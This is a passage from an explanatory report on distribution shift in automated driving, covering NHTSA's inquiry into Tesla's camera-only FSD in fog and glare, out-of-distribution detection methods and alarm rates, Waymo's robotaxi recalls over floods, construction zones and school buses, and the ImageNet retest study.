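Tesla removed radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022. At first it limited automatic steering in the new cars to 75 mph and made them keep a longer distance from the car in front. It also disabled the radar in cars already on the road. Some engineers had tried to reverse the decision, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. Former employees, test drivers and safety officials told the newspaper that crashes and near misses increased after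 Tesla stopped using radar, though interviews can't establish a crash rate.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough. On an April 2025 call with investors, transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he added that a Tesla costs about a quarter as much as a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars also use radar and lidar. In January 2026, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, also dismissed the need for extra sensors, according to New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy’s 'need AI, not sensors' claim* (2026).

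A person who can't see through fog usually knows it and slows down. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's system does the same, and this is where the comparison between the system and human drivers is weakest.

Musk also argues that extra sensors make a car less safe, asking in August 2025, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (quoted in Electrek, 2025). Disagreement between sensors is a real problem, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that in glare the camera misses 10% of vehicles ahead and the radar misses 5%, independently of each other. If the car brakes whenever either one reports a vehicle, it misses only 0.5%. But if the camera reports a vehicle that isn't there in 0.1% of moments and the radar does so in 1%, the car brakes needlessly about 11 times as often as it would with the camera alone.

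The argument is much weaker when the purpose is to warn the driver, because the system doesn't have to decide which sensor is right. If the radar shows a vehicle 200 feet ahead and the camera shows an empty road, one of them is wrong, and the driver should look. Tesla gave up that check when it removed radar, which left the cameras' own images as the main evidence of whether their view was clear.

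Critics objected to this lack of redundancy from the beginning, as IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts that cameras alone are enough for a system that assists a driver or roughly matches one. But he argues that with weak sensing, safety stops improving well before a car can drive without a human, according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. Dolgov and Musk each have a commercial interest in their opposing views.

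### Direct photon counting

On the same investor call, an analyst asked how Tesla would deal with sun glare, fog and dust. Musk replied that glare does not blind the cameras. Normally an image processor turns the sensor's raw light measurements into a picture that looks right to people, but this processing washes out the picture when the camera faces the sun. Tesla's software bypasses the processor and uses the raw measurements, a method Musk called direct photon counting. He said this lets the car drive almost straight at the sun and see slightly better in fog than the average person.

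The explanation is plausible for glare, as long as the sun doesn't overwhelm the sensor itself. It is less convincing for fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the lens. Raw data may preserve faint contrasts that processing would remove, but software can't detect a car if no light from it reaches the camera.

In a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla how far away its system can detect and identify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency also asked which cars have direct photon counting, and whether the technology would have helped in each crash.

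### Whether fog is a distribution shift

Hodge and colleagues list fog heavier than the designers expected as one cause of covariate shift. Fog can hide a car without changing its correct label, much as darkness does with a pedestrian in the case of the pedestrian detector. Musk described much the same problem on the investor call. He said that a good driver in California might do worse in a blizzard in Manhattan, and that separate settings for different regions could have some value.

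If the software judges small parts of an image separately, fog can also cause concept shift. A smooth grey patch above the road almost never contains a vehicle in clear weather, but an identical patch may hide one in fog, so P(Y|X) for the patch has changed. P(Y|X) for the whole image may not have changed, because the whole image shows that there is fog. Letting the software use the whole scene therefore fixes the problem, just as adding a date settles the question of which team Messi plays for.

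NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common during driving, and Tesla can collect examples from millions of cars. These conditions may therefore not have been rare in FSD's training data. Hodge and colleagues point out that a model can also fail to learn cases that are in its training data. If glare or fog removes the information the model needs, more training would not restore it.

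Poor visibility is probably within the system's operational design domain as Tesla has publicly described it. In its July letter, NHTSA lists a post in which Musk said FSD "can operate in all conditions" and one in which Tesla said it can drive in whiteouts. The agency asked whether such statements match what the system does in tests and on the road.

### How software can detect an unfamiliar input

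An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Tests on whole batches of data can show that a fleet's images have changed over a month, but a car entering a fog bank needs a check on its current image. The usual scores come from four sources.

**Confidence.** A classifier computes a raw score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities:

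probability of category k = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … )

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the raw scores. The simplest detector raises an alarm when the highest probability is low. It takes almost no computation, but the probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw scores. If the categories are car, truck and empty road, raw scores of 10, 7 and 6 give a probability of 94% for "car", and so do raw scores of 1, −2 and −3.

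**Energy.** The energy score uses the overall size of the raw scores, which the probabilities discard:

energy = −log(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … )

The first set of scores above has an energy of −10.1 and the second −1.1. Both have the same confidence, but the second input looks more suspicious because training tends to produce large scores for familiar objects. This advantage is an observed tendency and is not guaranteed for a given kind of fog.

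**Distance from the training data.** Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers, called features. The software stores the average features of the training images and measures how far a new image is from them. If one feature has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, an image with a value of 15 is 3.5 standard deviations away. With many features, a common measure is

distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

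where f is the new image's features, μ is the average and Σ records how the features vary together. This also picks up odd combinations of values that are each normal. It fails if the network has discarded the difference, for instance if it learned to give foggy and empty roads nearly the same features.

Developers can train five networks from different random starting points and raise an alarm when their answers differ. The networks tend to agree on familiar images, because they were trained to give the same answers there, and to differ on unfamiliar ones. But five networks trained on the same images can share a mistake, and they need about five times the computing power of one. Two types of sensor are less likely to share a mistake, since glare that blinds a camera has little effect on a radar.

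*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, the 2024 study that used the example of the unseen bicycle, compared many such methods. Training a network on sample outliers did best on the standard small benchmarks but did poorly on larger ones, where scores that depend on the magnitude of the network's features did better.

### Why networks can be confident about unfamiliar inputs

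A classifier's probabilities must add up to 100% across the categories it was trained on. Unless the developers add a "none of these" category, the classifier still has to label an image unlike any in its training data as a car, a truck or an empty road.

The probability can also rise as the input moves away from the training data. Suppose a detector with one input x estimates the probability of a clear road as 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), and was trained only on examples with x between −2 and 2. At x = 1 the probability is 88%. At x = 5, where the detector has no examples, it is 99.995%. The formula continues the trend from the training data, and nothing in training penalised it for doing so. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a common type of neural network behaves similarly. Under mild conditions, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence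 arbitrarily close to 100%.

Fog makes images more uniform instead of more extreme. A network that has learned to find vehicles by their edges and shadows will miss one that fog has reduced to a grey patch. In training, patches without edges almost never contained a vehicle, so the network may classify the road as empty with high confidence.

### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether any method trained only on familiar examples could be guaranteed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Detection counts as learnable if, with enough familiar examples, the method's performance gets arbitrarily close to that of the best detector of its type, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

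If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, no method trained only on familiar inputs can make the best decision everywhere. Suppose a slightly hazy image could come from an ordinary morning or from the edge of a fog bank. The best decision is to trust the image where fog banks are rare and to raise an alarm where they are common. But the training images are the same in both places, because they contain no fog banks. Any method trained on them will therefore make the same decision in both places and be wrong in one.

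Even without overlap, detection is not learnable for detectors of limited flexibility if the number of different inputs they may have to accept is unlimited. It becomes learnable when the number of possible inputs is finite and the detectors are flexible enough to separate them in every possible way. Digital images meet the first condition, but even a 100-by-100-pixel image with 256 shades of grey has 256^10,000 possible versions, and at that scale a guarantee that holds "with enough examples" has little practical value.

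These results matter less for Tesla because glare, fog and dust are known conditions. A company can collect thousands of foggy images, label them and train an ordinary classifier to recognise fog. Tesla appears to have done something like this. In its letter, NHTSA asks for the size of the training and test sets behind two of Tesla's updates, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and for the number of examples with fog, glare or dust.

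Distribution shift can also affect a detector trained this way. If Tesla trained it on processed images and then switched to raw light measurements ("direct photon counting"), its inputs would have changed in every kind of weather. NHTSA has asked whether Tesla adjusted the detector's thresholds because of direct photon counting.

### How many warnings would be right

A very accurate detector can still give mostly false warnings when the problem it detects is rare, as can a test for a rare disease. Suppose the cameras are degraded in 1 of every 1,000 seconds of driving, and a detector correctly flags 95% of those seconds but also falsely flags 1% of the others. The first row below shows the result for 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

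| | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving, 0.1% of seconds degraded | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| The same, with false alarms cut to 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| A foggy morning, 20% of seconds degraded | 19,000 | 800 | 96% |

Ordinary driving would produce 36 false warnings an hour. A driver who learns that 10 of every 11 warnings are false will start to ignore them. Even if the false alarm rate were ten times lower, only half of the warnings would be correct.

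The original detector is right 96% of the time on a foggy morning, a case where label shift helps. The car could take advantage of this shift by using information from outside the camera images, such as a weather report or the sun's position, to lower the detector's threshold when trouble is likely.

Another remedy is to warn only after three alarms in three successive seconds. If the detector's errors were independent, this would cut false warnings to about one in a million and still catch 86% of three-second stretches of degraded vision. But the errors are not independent, because a low sun behind thin cloud that causes one error may keep causing them for minutes. The rule also delays the warning by two seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels 190 feet.

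Unneeded warnings and unneeded braking cause different problems. On the day of its letter to Tesla, NHTSA closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). False alarms can still do harm, but the decision suggests that a car could respond to doubtful visibility by easing off the accelerator. A system that slows the car gently can tolerate more false alarms than one that warns the driver, because it does not depend on the driver's trust.

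NHTSA has asked Tesla for the detector's counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It also asked what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. Raising the detector's threshold would cause more misses, as with the sepsis alarm. To reduce false braking without missing more real cases, Tesla would need a better detector or better sensors.

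### The time a driver needs

A correct warning is useful only if the driver has time to act on it. At 65 mph, a driver who needs 3 seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking travels 286 feet in that time. Braking hard on a dry road takes about another 200 feet, so the car stops after nearly 490 feet. If fog hides a stopped vehicle until it is 300 feet away, the driver will hit it.

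A warning that comes when the obstacle appears is therefore too late, as is the kind NHTSA describes, which comes "immediately before the crash". The warning has to come when visibility falls, and even then the car must slow down. With 300 feet of visibility and the same 3 seconds, the driver could stop in time only from about 45 mph or less. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether the system brakes or slows before it hands over control, and how many seconds pass between the first sign of poor visibility, the alert and the handover.

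The form of the warning also affects how fast drivers react. A 2019 review of 129 studies, led by Bo Zhang, found that drivers took over sooner after a sound or vibration than after a visual request alone, and later if they had been holding a device or looking away from the road. In 2024, according to NHTSA, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Its reasons are not public. If most of the alerts were false, removing the chime would annoy drivers less, but a driver who is looking away may not see a yellow message.

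Tesla has also encouraged drivers to expect that they can look away. On the April 2025 call, Musk said that requiring drivers to pay attention reduced the value of FSD and that Tesla would gradually relax the requirement. Later a user asked on X about texting while using FSD, and Musk replied that it was allowed "depending on context of surrounding traffic".

The driver is a weaker backup in fog or glare than in the conditions of the Tempe crash, where an attentive operator could have seen the pedestrian from far away. Fog that hides a vehicle from the cameras usually hides it from the driver too. The driver may understand the situation better than the software but, like the car, has no radar.

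### Missing crash records

Nobody outside Tesla can say how often FSD crashes in poor visibility, because the counts of crashes and miles are both incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all the relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting in some periods.

Tesla has also reported some crashes late. It reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 on 27 June 2024, seven months afterwards. By October 2025, NHTSA had opened an audit because it had found numerous Tesla reports filed several months or more after the crashes, according to its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

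The labelling problem may affect the technology as well as the statistics. If engineers cannot reliably identify the crashes that happened in fog, it will be harder for them to collect the examples their detector missed, which are the most useful for improving it.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly miles driven by each model, with FSD on and with people driving. These totals would not be enough to judge FSD in poor visibility unless Tesla can separate out the miles driven in fog, glare and dust. People also crash more in those conditions, so FSD should be compared with human drivers on the same roads in the same weather.

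In one of its requests, NHTSA asks Tesla for all emails, test records and safety assessments related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The document is not public, and its title is not evidence of what Tesla's tests found.

Tesla's 24 answers were due on 12 August 2026. At Tesla's request, NHTSA postponed the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). These include the answers on direct photon counting, the radar document, the individual crashes and the reduction of false alarms. By early December there was no public sign of a recall or a decision to close the case.

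## Waymo's robotaxis at floods, roadworks and school buses

Waymo runs driverless robotaxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. Between December 2025 and November 2026 it recalled them over how they handled stopped school buses, flooded roads, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes and police officers directing traffic. Waymo owns all the cars, so a recall means it changes their software or the rules about where and when they drive.

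Unlike a Tesla, a Waymo car has no driver who can take over in a difficult situation. It has to deal with the situation or stop, sometimes after requesting advice from a remote agent, so Waymo relies heavily on keeping its cars out of situations they can't handle.

### The operational design domain

Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on a scale from the engineering body SAE International. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that a Level 4 car does all the driving without human intervention, but only in restricted areas or conditions. These limits are called the operational design domain, and Waymo sets them by the maps its cars use, the types of road they may take and the weather they may drive in.

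The domain determines the deployment distribution, because it decides which conditions can occur at all. A fleet's overall risk is a sum over those conditions:

risk per mile = Σ (share of miles in the condition) × (risk per mile in that condition)

When a company adds a city or a type of road, its cars encounter some situations for the first time. This is mostly covariate shift, since the right way to drive past a row of cones on a freeway was the same before Waymo's cars arrived there. Unlike a hospital in a pandemic, the company chooses when the shift happens and can prepare for it.

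Waymo has quickly expanded where its cars drive. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and was preparing to enter more than 20 further cities in 2026 (Knutsson, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*). By November 2026 its cars used freeways in Phoenix, Miami, Austin, Los Angeles County and the San Francisco Bay Area (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

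Each expansion follows closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Such tests cover common conditions in a new place well but rare ones poorly. If a car meets a confusing freeway closure once in 500,000 miles on average, a 500,000-mile test has a 37% chance of including none.

The recalls differ in which software they cover, and this helps with attribution:

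| Recall | Cars | Software covered | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 20 August to 5 November 2025 | Drove on before the bus had withdrawn its stop arm |
| Floods, May 2026 | 3,791 | March 2022 to 20 April 2026 | Slowed for deep water but did not stop |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | March 2022 to 19 May 2026 | Entered closed freeway zones at speed |
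| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generations | Entered closed lanes and kept driving |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generations | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals |

The school bus recall covers a few weeks of software, while the flood and construction recalls cover software going back four years. This suggests that no recent release caused the flood and construction faults, and that the cars had started to encounter situations that had been rare in their earlier driving.

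### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept it into a creek (Claims Journal, *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods*, 2026).

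Waymo's car detected the hazard but responded wrongly, so a better detector alone would not have helped. In the Tesla crashes, by contrast, the software may have failed to detect that the cameras had lost visibility.

Slowing down for water without stopping is usually sensible, because most water on a road is shallow and a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. If driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as stopping for a puddle, the car should stop whenever the probability of deep water is above 1/51, or about 2%. It should therefore slow down and continue in ordinary rain if 0.5% of the water it meets there is too deep, but stop in a flash flood if the share is 25%, even when the water looks the same.

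That would be label shift, and a rule tuned to ordinary rain would fail in the way Waymo describes. These numbers are invented, and the real software may weigh the risks differently, but they show why a weather report is useful even when the car can already detect the water.

The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood. It could have acted sooner. High water in San Antonio had caught another of its cars about two weeks earlier, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. The chronology in Waymo's filing begins on 20 April.

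The restrictions failed a month later, on 20 May, when an empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo was monitoring the National Weather Service's flood alerts to decide where its cars could drive, but this car reached the water before the service issued one, Claims Journal reported.

### Freeway construction zones

According to Waymo's filing on construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into a construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five did the same on 19 April. The software had not recognised the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made its cars better at recognising closures.

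On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both.

These causes need different remedies. Training on more closures should help if a model does not recognise them. If it recognises a closure but ranks it below another hazard, such as fast traffic behind, engineers have to correct how the system uses what it perceives, because more pictures of cones will not change the ranking. The Uber car needed the same kind of correction, since its software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

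Road authorities had planned the Phoenix closures, so Waymo could have added them to its maps in advance. To that extent, the failure came from missing information, which Waymo could have supplied without relying on a model.

Waymo halted freeway driving again on 19 May and began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority relative to other hazards and made cars slow down if they might be inside one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave remote agents more ways to help. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

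### Closed lanes and police signals

The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

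On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action, Paoletto reported. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

The June update may have reduced incursions per freeway mile, but it did not end them. Every closure has its own arrangement of cones, signs, trucks and workers, so showing that a fix handles the dozen or so incidents it was built from is weak evidence that it will handle the next closure.

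On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

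If the car dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, the fault resembles one in the Uber test car, which discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. A human driver would remember that the officer was still there. This hardly counts as distribution shift, because large vehicles routinely pass between drivers and traffic police.

### School buses and the release of August 2025

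US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around its front and along its side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains how such a thing could happen:

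1. The car stops, or starts to stop, for the bus.
2. The software predicts what the bus and other road users intend to do.
3. From these predictions, it may conclude that the car is blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. A feature meant to keep the car out of such vehicles' way then makes it drive on, although the stop arm is still out.

The feature in the last step predated the software release of 20 August 2025, but Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with that release, which changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first incident it knows of was on 22 September.

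Under the attribution test from the start of the report, the change was in the system rather than on the road. The software that decides when to move still faced a kind of shift, because its inputs are the predictions and Waymo had replaced the method that produced them. A new prediction method can be more accurate on average and still cause problems if it makes different mistakes from the old one, because engineers tuned the rest of the system around the old mistakes. The mismatch between Celsius and Fahrenheit is a simpler case of the same problem.

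The start of the school year is another possible explanation. Waymo had opened to the public in Austin only in March 2025 and in Atlanta in June, so autumn 2025 was its first start of a school year in either city. Its cars would have met many more school buses in September than in July, whatever software they ran. The timing alone therefore can't distinguish a bad release from a seasonal change in the mix of inputs. Waymo's engineers had better evidence, because they could examine why individual cars had moved off. They could also have run the old and new software on the same recorded encounters, which is the cleanest way to separate a change in the system from a change in the world.

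Waymo found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. Between 5 and 17 November, it installed a fix so that the car no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The company linked the fault to 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions.

### Violations after the fix

The incidents continued past mid-November, when they should have ended if the August release had been their only cause. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 cars to assess whether the fix was adequate. NHTSA said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools had documented six. In one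 of the Austin violations, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

The update may have reduced the number of incidents per week even though most of them happened after it. It was completed about eight weeks after the first known incident, and about 36 weeks of school followed before NHTSA's announcement. Even if the weekly number of incidents had fallen by three quarters, more than half of them would have come after the update. The update may have corrected the fault it addressed and left others.

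One incident clearly had a different cause, a remote agent's mistake. At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB, which is investigating this and similar incidents in Austin, found that five other vehicles passed the bus.

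The car stopped and requested help, which is roughly what researchers recommend when a model receives a doubtful input, but the agent who responded made a mistake. Retraining the driving model would not prevent a repeat. Waymo could instead show agents clearer video, require a second opinion, or keep the car stopped whenever it detects an extended stop arm.

In its December recall filing, Waymo responded to safety concerns by noting that no collisions had resulted and that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Its safety board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on a recall. The behaviour of the other five drivers in Austin suggests that the human rate is not low. But unlike one driver's bad habit, a fault in a software release affects every car that has it.

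### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

A fleet can also fail when each car handles the situation reasonably well. On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

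Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, though a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to go, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco blackout. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars had to wait, which added to the congestion, according to eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*.

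This can happen abruptly. Suppose 20 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, there is hardly any wait. If requests rise to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait 15 minutes.

This was covariate shift, because dark traffic signals went from rare to common while the right response to each stayed the same. Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed the problem. According to IoT Insider, Waymo said the power cut had exposed limits in processes designed for its early deployment, so the growth of its fleet was part of the change.

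During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so it could bring them back in waves. It also announced an update to let them cross dark intersections "more decisively", as Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported. That should shorten the queue, but it also means fewer human checks. The Austin agent's wrong answer is a reason not to value those checks too highly, though it is only one case.

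### New software or a narrower domain

In the formula for overall risk, new software is meant to reduce the risk within a condition. Narrowing the domain instead cuts that condition's share of miles to zero, without changing the software.

Restricting where and when the cars drive is much faster than updating their software. Waymo restricted driving on the day of the San Antonio flood, and it stopped freeway driving one day after the incidents in the Bay Area. The software update for construction zones reached the last car six weeks after those incidents, and the school bus fix took eight weeks from the first known school bus incident. A company can also restrict driving before it understands the cause of a failure. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists the halt to freeway driving as an interim measure while Waymo developed its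 update.

Restricting where the cars can drive works best when the boundary is easy to recognise. A car can detect whether it is on a freeway, so banning freeways almost guarantees that it will avoid freeway construction zones. Nobody knows exactly which roads will flood, and the Atlanta car entered a flooded road before any restriction was in place. If a restriction depends on weather alerts, the weather service has to detect the danger instead of the car. Maps have a similar weakness, since they can include closures planned by a road authority but not those police improvise after a crash.

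After the Atlanta incident, Waymo made its weather limits stricter. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that by 21 May the company had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and that service in San Antonio had been suspended since late April. Halting service protects passengers from floods, but it also cancels every ride in the city, including the great majority that would not have encountered a flood.

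Waymo could also restrict the hours when its cars drive, which suits school buses because they run on a timetable. A letter about the 19 Austin violations had asked the company to stop driving at certain times. Before Waymo filed its school bus recall, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked whether it had done so. In the incident on 12 January, at least one Waymo car was on the road in Austin while a school bus was collecting students.

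Restricting robotaxi service can affect safety as well as fares, because passengers still have to travel, and many will drive or ride with a human driver. If Waymo's cars really have 95% fewer serious crashes on those trips, sending the trips back to human drivers would multiply their serious crashes by 20. But the 95% figure is an average, and it is least likely to apply where the case for restricting service is strongest. The calculation is therefore a stronger argument against suspending service across a whole city on a cloudy day than against keeping robotaxis off a freeway with workers on it.

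Narrowing the domain also leaves Waymo without driverless experience in the excluded conditions, so it learns about them more slowly. Similarly, a lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. Waymo reduces this problem by continuing to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Potter.

### Average safety and rare conditions

Waymo reports that its robotaxis have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. Outside evidence supports this, though not all of it is fully independent. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those against human drivers. It found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Other parties decide whether to make a claim, so a company cannot easily keep inconvenient crashes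 out of the data.

These results make it likely that Waymo's cars have been much safer than human drivers on the roads where they have done most of their driving. The results are less informative about the recalls. A 2025 Waymo study of 56.7 million driverless miles covered only ordinary streets, not freeways. Most of the incidents behind the recalls caused no crash, so they don't appear in crash statistics. If Waymo parks its cars during storms while the human benchmark includes driving in storms, part of the difference comes from Waymo avoiding those conditions.

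A good average also puts only a loose limit on how bad a system can be in a rare condition. If the cars and the human drivers cover the same mix of miles, then

relative risk in the condition ≤ overall relative risk ÷ the condition's share of human crashes

A 95% reduction in serious crashes means an overall relative risk of 0.05. If freeway construction zones accounted for 0.5% of human drivers' serious crashes, Waymo's cars could be up to 10 times as dangerous as people in those zones (0.05/0.005) and still have 95% fewer serious crashes overall, provided they had none elsewhere. The overall figure can rule out that the cars are more dangerous than people in a given condition only if that condition accounts for at least 5% of human drivers' serious crashes.

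Incident counts per mile have the same weakness. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA. At that pace, they drove about 14 million miles in the seven weeks when they received the 12 school bus citations, or one citation per 1.2 million miles. But a car can pass a school bus illegally only if it meets one. If the cars met a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, they would have had about 1,400 encounters and been cited in almost 1% of them. The share of encounters with a violation would be higher, because many violations bring no citation.

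None of the 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes involved a collision, but this is only limited reassurance, because the chance of a collision per incident could still be as high as 24% at the 95% confidence level. That figure also assumes that the incidents were independent, which isn't true of the three cars that entered the same closure.

Before it lifts its ban, California's Department of Motor Vehicles wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This is the right kind of evidence because it covers the conditions in which the cars failed, but collecting it takes a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a car mishandles fewer than 1 in 100 closures, Waymo would need about 300 varied closures without a failure. It would have to repeat at least some of them after a major software update, because updates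 can introduce new faults. The August 2025 release, for example, gave cars a fault around school buses that, according to Waymo, they had not shown before.

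## How much accuracy models lose in controlled tests

The cases so far show how models fail, but they can't show how often a shift reduces accuracy or by how much. People investigate crashes and large losses, but few investigate a model that works as well in a new hospital as it did before, or one that gets slightly worse while no one is checking its answers. If 1,000 hospitals install a model and ten report problems, the other 990 may have had no problems or may not have checked for them.

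In real failures, several things also tend to change at once. Zillow's market slowed after the company had allegedly raised its offers, so how much each contributed to the loss could only be roughly estimated. In a controlled test, researchers compare scores on labelled examples that differ in a known way and keep everything else as similar as they can.

### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image models. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by repeating the steps that had produced the old one. They collected photographs uploaded to the website Flickr in about the same years, and paid online workers to pick out those that showed a given category, such as goldfish. This gave them 10,000 new images. They also made 2,000 new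 images for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. Every model they tested did worse on the new images:

| | Accuracy on the old test | Accuracy on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, an early neural network | 88.5% | 77.5% |

Chance can't explain losses of this size, since it would rarely move a score on 10,000 images by more than one percentage point. Another possible cause was overfitting to the old test. Researchers had tuned their models on it for years, so the newest models should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less than the old ones. On ImageNet, the scores followed the line

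new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

so each extra point on the old test came with 1.11 points on the new one. Overfitting that costs every model the same amount would still fit this line, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, but they think the new images were simply harder.

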